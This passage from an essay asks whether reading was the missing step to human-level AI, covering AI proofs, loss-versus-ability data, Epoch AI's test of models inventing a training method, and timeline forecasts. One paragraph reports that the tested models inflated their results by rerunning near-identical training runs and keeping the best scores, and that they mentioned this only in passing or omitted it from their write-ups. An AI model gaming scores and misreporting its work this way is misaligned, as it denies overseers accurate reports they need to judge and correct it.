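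*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input while writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as 110 novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's 92 references range from the complexity of logic problems to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The list partly reflects how the paper was written up, so it does not prove that the model needed all those sources. But the model, unlike AlphaZero, came close to doing what Russell wanted from a reading machine, which was to build on the written findings of many predecessors.

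A month later, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

### What later training added

Developers had trained the models to solve problems as well as to read, so these discoveries don't settle the matter in Bostrom's favour, as they would if the models had only learned to read. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 help to separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The table uses values from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

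| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured the loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only within a company. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Kaplan attributes gains like this to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A model can therefore become much more capable without getting better at predicting text, the task through which it learned language.

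Better prediction still helps, since the strongest recent Claude models also have the lowest losses. But a given drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, its models' abilities did not start improving faster to the same degree.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what pretraining has supplied, because it can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed. If a model solves one problem in a hundred, a thousand attempts will give about ten successes. If it solves one in a billion because it cannot understand the questions, a thousand attempts will almost certainly give none. Learning to read therefore made reinforcement learning possible but did not replace it.

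Tools also help by exposing mistakes. Lean rejects faulty proofs, which puts an AI doing mathematics in a position closer to AlphaZero's, where the rules determine who has won.

### Reinventing a training method

Much research has no such check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a new way to train other models. Epoch chose a technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on this technique. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

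Epoch measured success as a share of the human method's improvement:

(model's score − starting score) / (human method's score − starting score)

If the existing method scored 50 and the human one 60, for example, a model's method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. Sol's method achieved 15%, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The 15% figure compares methods after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to.

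Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance moves a score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

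The follow-up tests bear more directly on reading. A model can evidently read a description of a method without being able to make it work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the work was under way, and their training data probably included the paper. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method, but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and that model did not match the published method either.

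This was a single task, and the standard was demanding. Epoch compared the models with a successful human attempt to invent a training method, and most such attempts fail. The models that refuted the exponential time hypothesis were also unreleased, while Epoch tested public ones. Still, the difference between the two results makes sense, because a proof is easy to check, while a training method takes hours of computing to test and the results are noisy. Somebody therefore has to judge which idea to test next.

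People still make most such judgments. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, so someone else would need to finish the work.

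Language understanding was therefore not sufficient for human-level AI in the sense Bostrom's readers would have understood. Models that read well needed much more training before they could do original mathematics, and they still can't do everything that people do. Someone who believes that language is AI-complete could reply that no model yet reads at a fully human level, and point to the errors with "not" or with long novels. But the claim becomes unfalsifiable if every remaining weakness counts as a failure to understand language.

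### A new idea, or engineering and scale

The main idea behind large language models is old, which supports the view that they came from engineering rather than a new breakthrough. Russell has pointed out that the first language model dates from 1913, and that nobody thought of language models as a basis for intelligence. People used them to predict the next word, as a phone does. Attention and reinforcement learning also existed before anyone built a large language model. If the transformer was the missing breakthrough, it had already been published when the books by Russell and by Marcus and Davis came out.

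Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure what had changed since then. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

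Patel and Han warn against reading this as favouring patient work on data over new ideas, because the main benefit of better designs was to make very large models trainable at all. Without them, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of why small experiments can mislead: a design might save only about 10% in a small model but make a large one four times as efficient.

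The comparison also starts too late to settle the question. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer trained to predict text. The experiment therefore measures improvements to that approach, not how far developers would have got without it.

Kaplan gives ideas a larger role, writing that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. He thinks a developer might stay at the forefront without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

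This counts against the view that developers simply bought bigger computers. But "algorithmic progress" covers any change that gets more ability out of the same computation, including hundreds of small adjustments to data and training, so it doesn't have to involve a breakthrough of the kind Russell had in mind. Kaplan also says that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research, because finding the improvements takes so many experiments. If the ideas come from running experiments at scale, their contribution is hard to separate from that of computing power.

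Whether language understanding was a missing breakthrough depends on what kind of idea people expected. Marcus and Davis thought machines needed explicit mechanisms for combining meanings and maintaining a model of a story. No such theory of language arrived. The methods that worked were general ones that also worked outside language. AlphaFold uses attention, and AlphaZero learned from the results of its own attempts. Yet most of the field had not expected that predicting text at scale would teach models grammar, facts and some reasoning. An advance was needed, but it was mainly a discovery about what known methods could do, and researchers made it by trying them.

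### Where Russell and Marcus stand now

Russell has changed his view of how AI will reach human level more than his view of how far away that is. In a January 2026 interview, he said that large language models were running into limits. He thought reasoning models came closer to general AI, and described them as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically search through many possible steps. That description fits some systems better than others, because many reasoning models learn to write out their steps without a separate search program.

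He thought even this would probably not be enough and that other new ideas were needed, but he declined to say what they might be. He gave about a 25% chance that the breakthroughs would come before an AI investment bubble burst. He did not name reading as the obstacle, though it had been first on his list in 2019. Results from that autumn, after the interview, make his point about limits harder to maintain for mathematics, but they do less to answer his older concern about planning over long periods.

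Marcus now criticizes generative AI mainly for its unreliability and cost. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 13 November 2026), he wrote that the systems were still poor at following instructions, that studies had found little return on investment in them, and that the companies behind them had never been reliably profitable. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected and that some future form of AI might be better.

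The post came two weeks after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and does not discuss it. Its argument could be right about the finances without bearing on what the models can do, since a machine that reads and proves theorems can still lose money. His complaint about instructions is more relevant to the old debate, but it is a much weaker charge than functional illiteracy, because a system that follows instructions unreliably must understand many of them.

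### How forecasts moved

As long as reading seemed to need an unknown breakthrough, anyone forecasting human-level AI had to guess when that breakthrough would come. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, shortly before and after ChatGPT made language models widely known. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That is a large change for one year, though other developments that year may have contributed.

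More recent forecasts concentrate on coding and research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group then considered 2027 the single most likely year for general AI, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. A year later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because agents were completing longer programming tasks sooner than he had expected. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

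The large shift came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that, if nobody deliberately slowed development, AI would probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only an even chance of this happening before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

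Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, research automation has already begun to speed itself up. But outsiders cannot check most of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

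Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was only getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Such a boost would speed up progress only once, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep speeding it up.

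The forecast does not depend entirely on which explanation is right. Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and still got a date in the second half of 2027. That calculation assumes that the recent pace will last and that skill at choosing research directions will keep improving steadily, though Epoch's test found public models weak at that skill.

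If the forecast proves correct, Bostrom's claim will look more accurate than it does now. GPT-4, which could answer questions about most ordinary texts, came out in March 2023. If human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, his very short step will have taken four or five years, which is not long for a field that had spent six decades trying to get machines to read.
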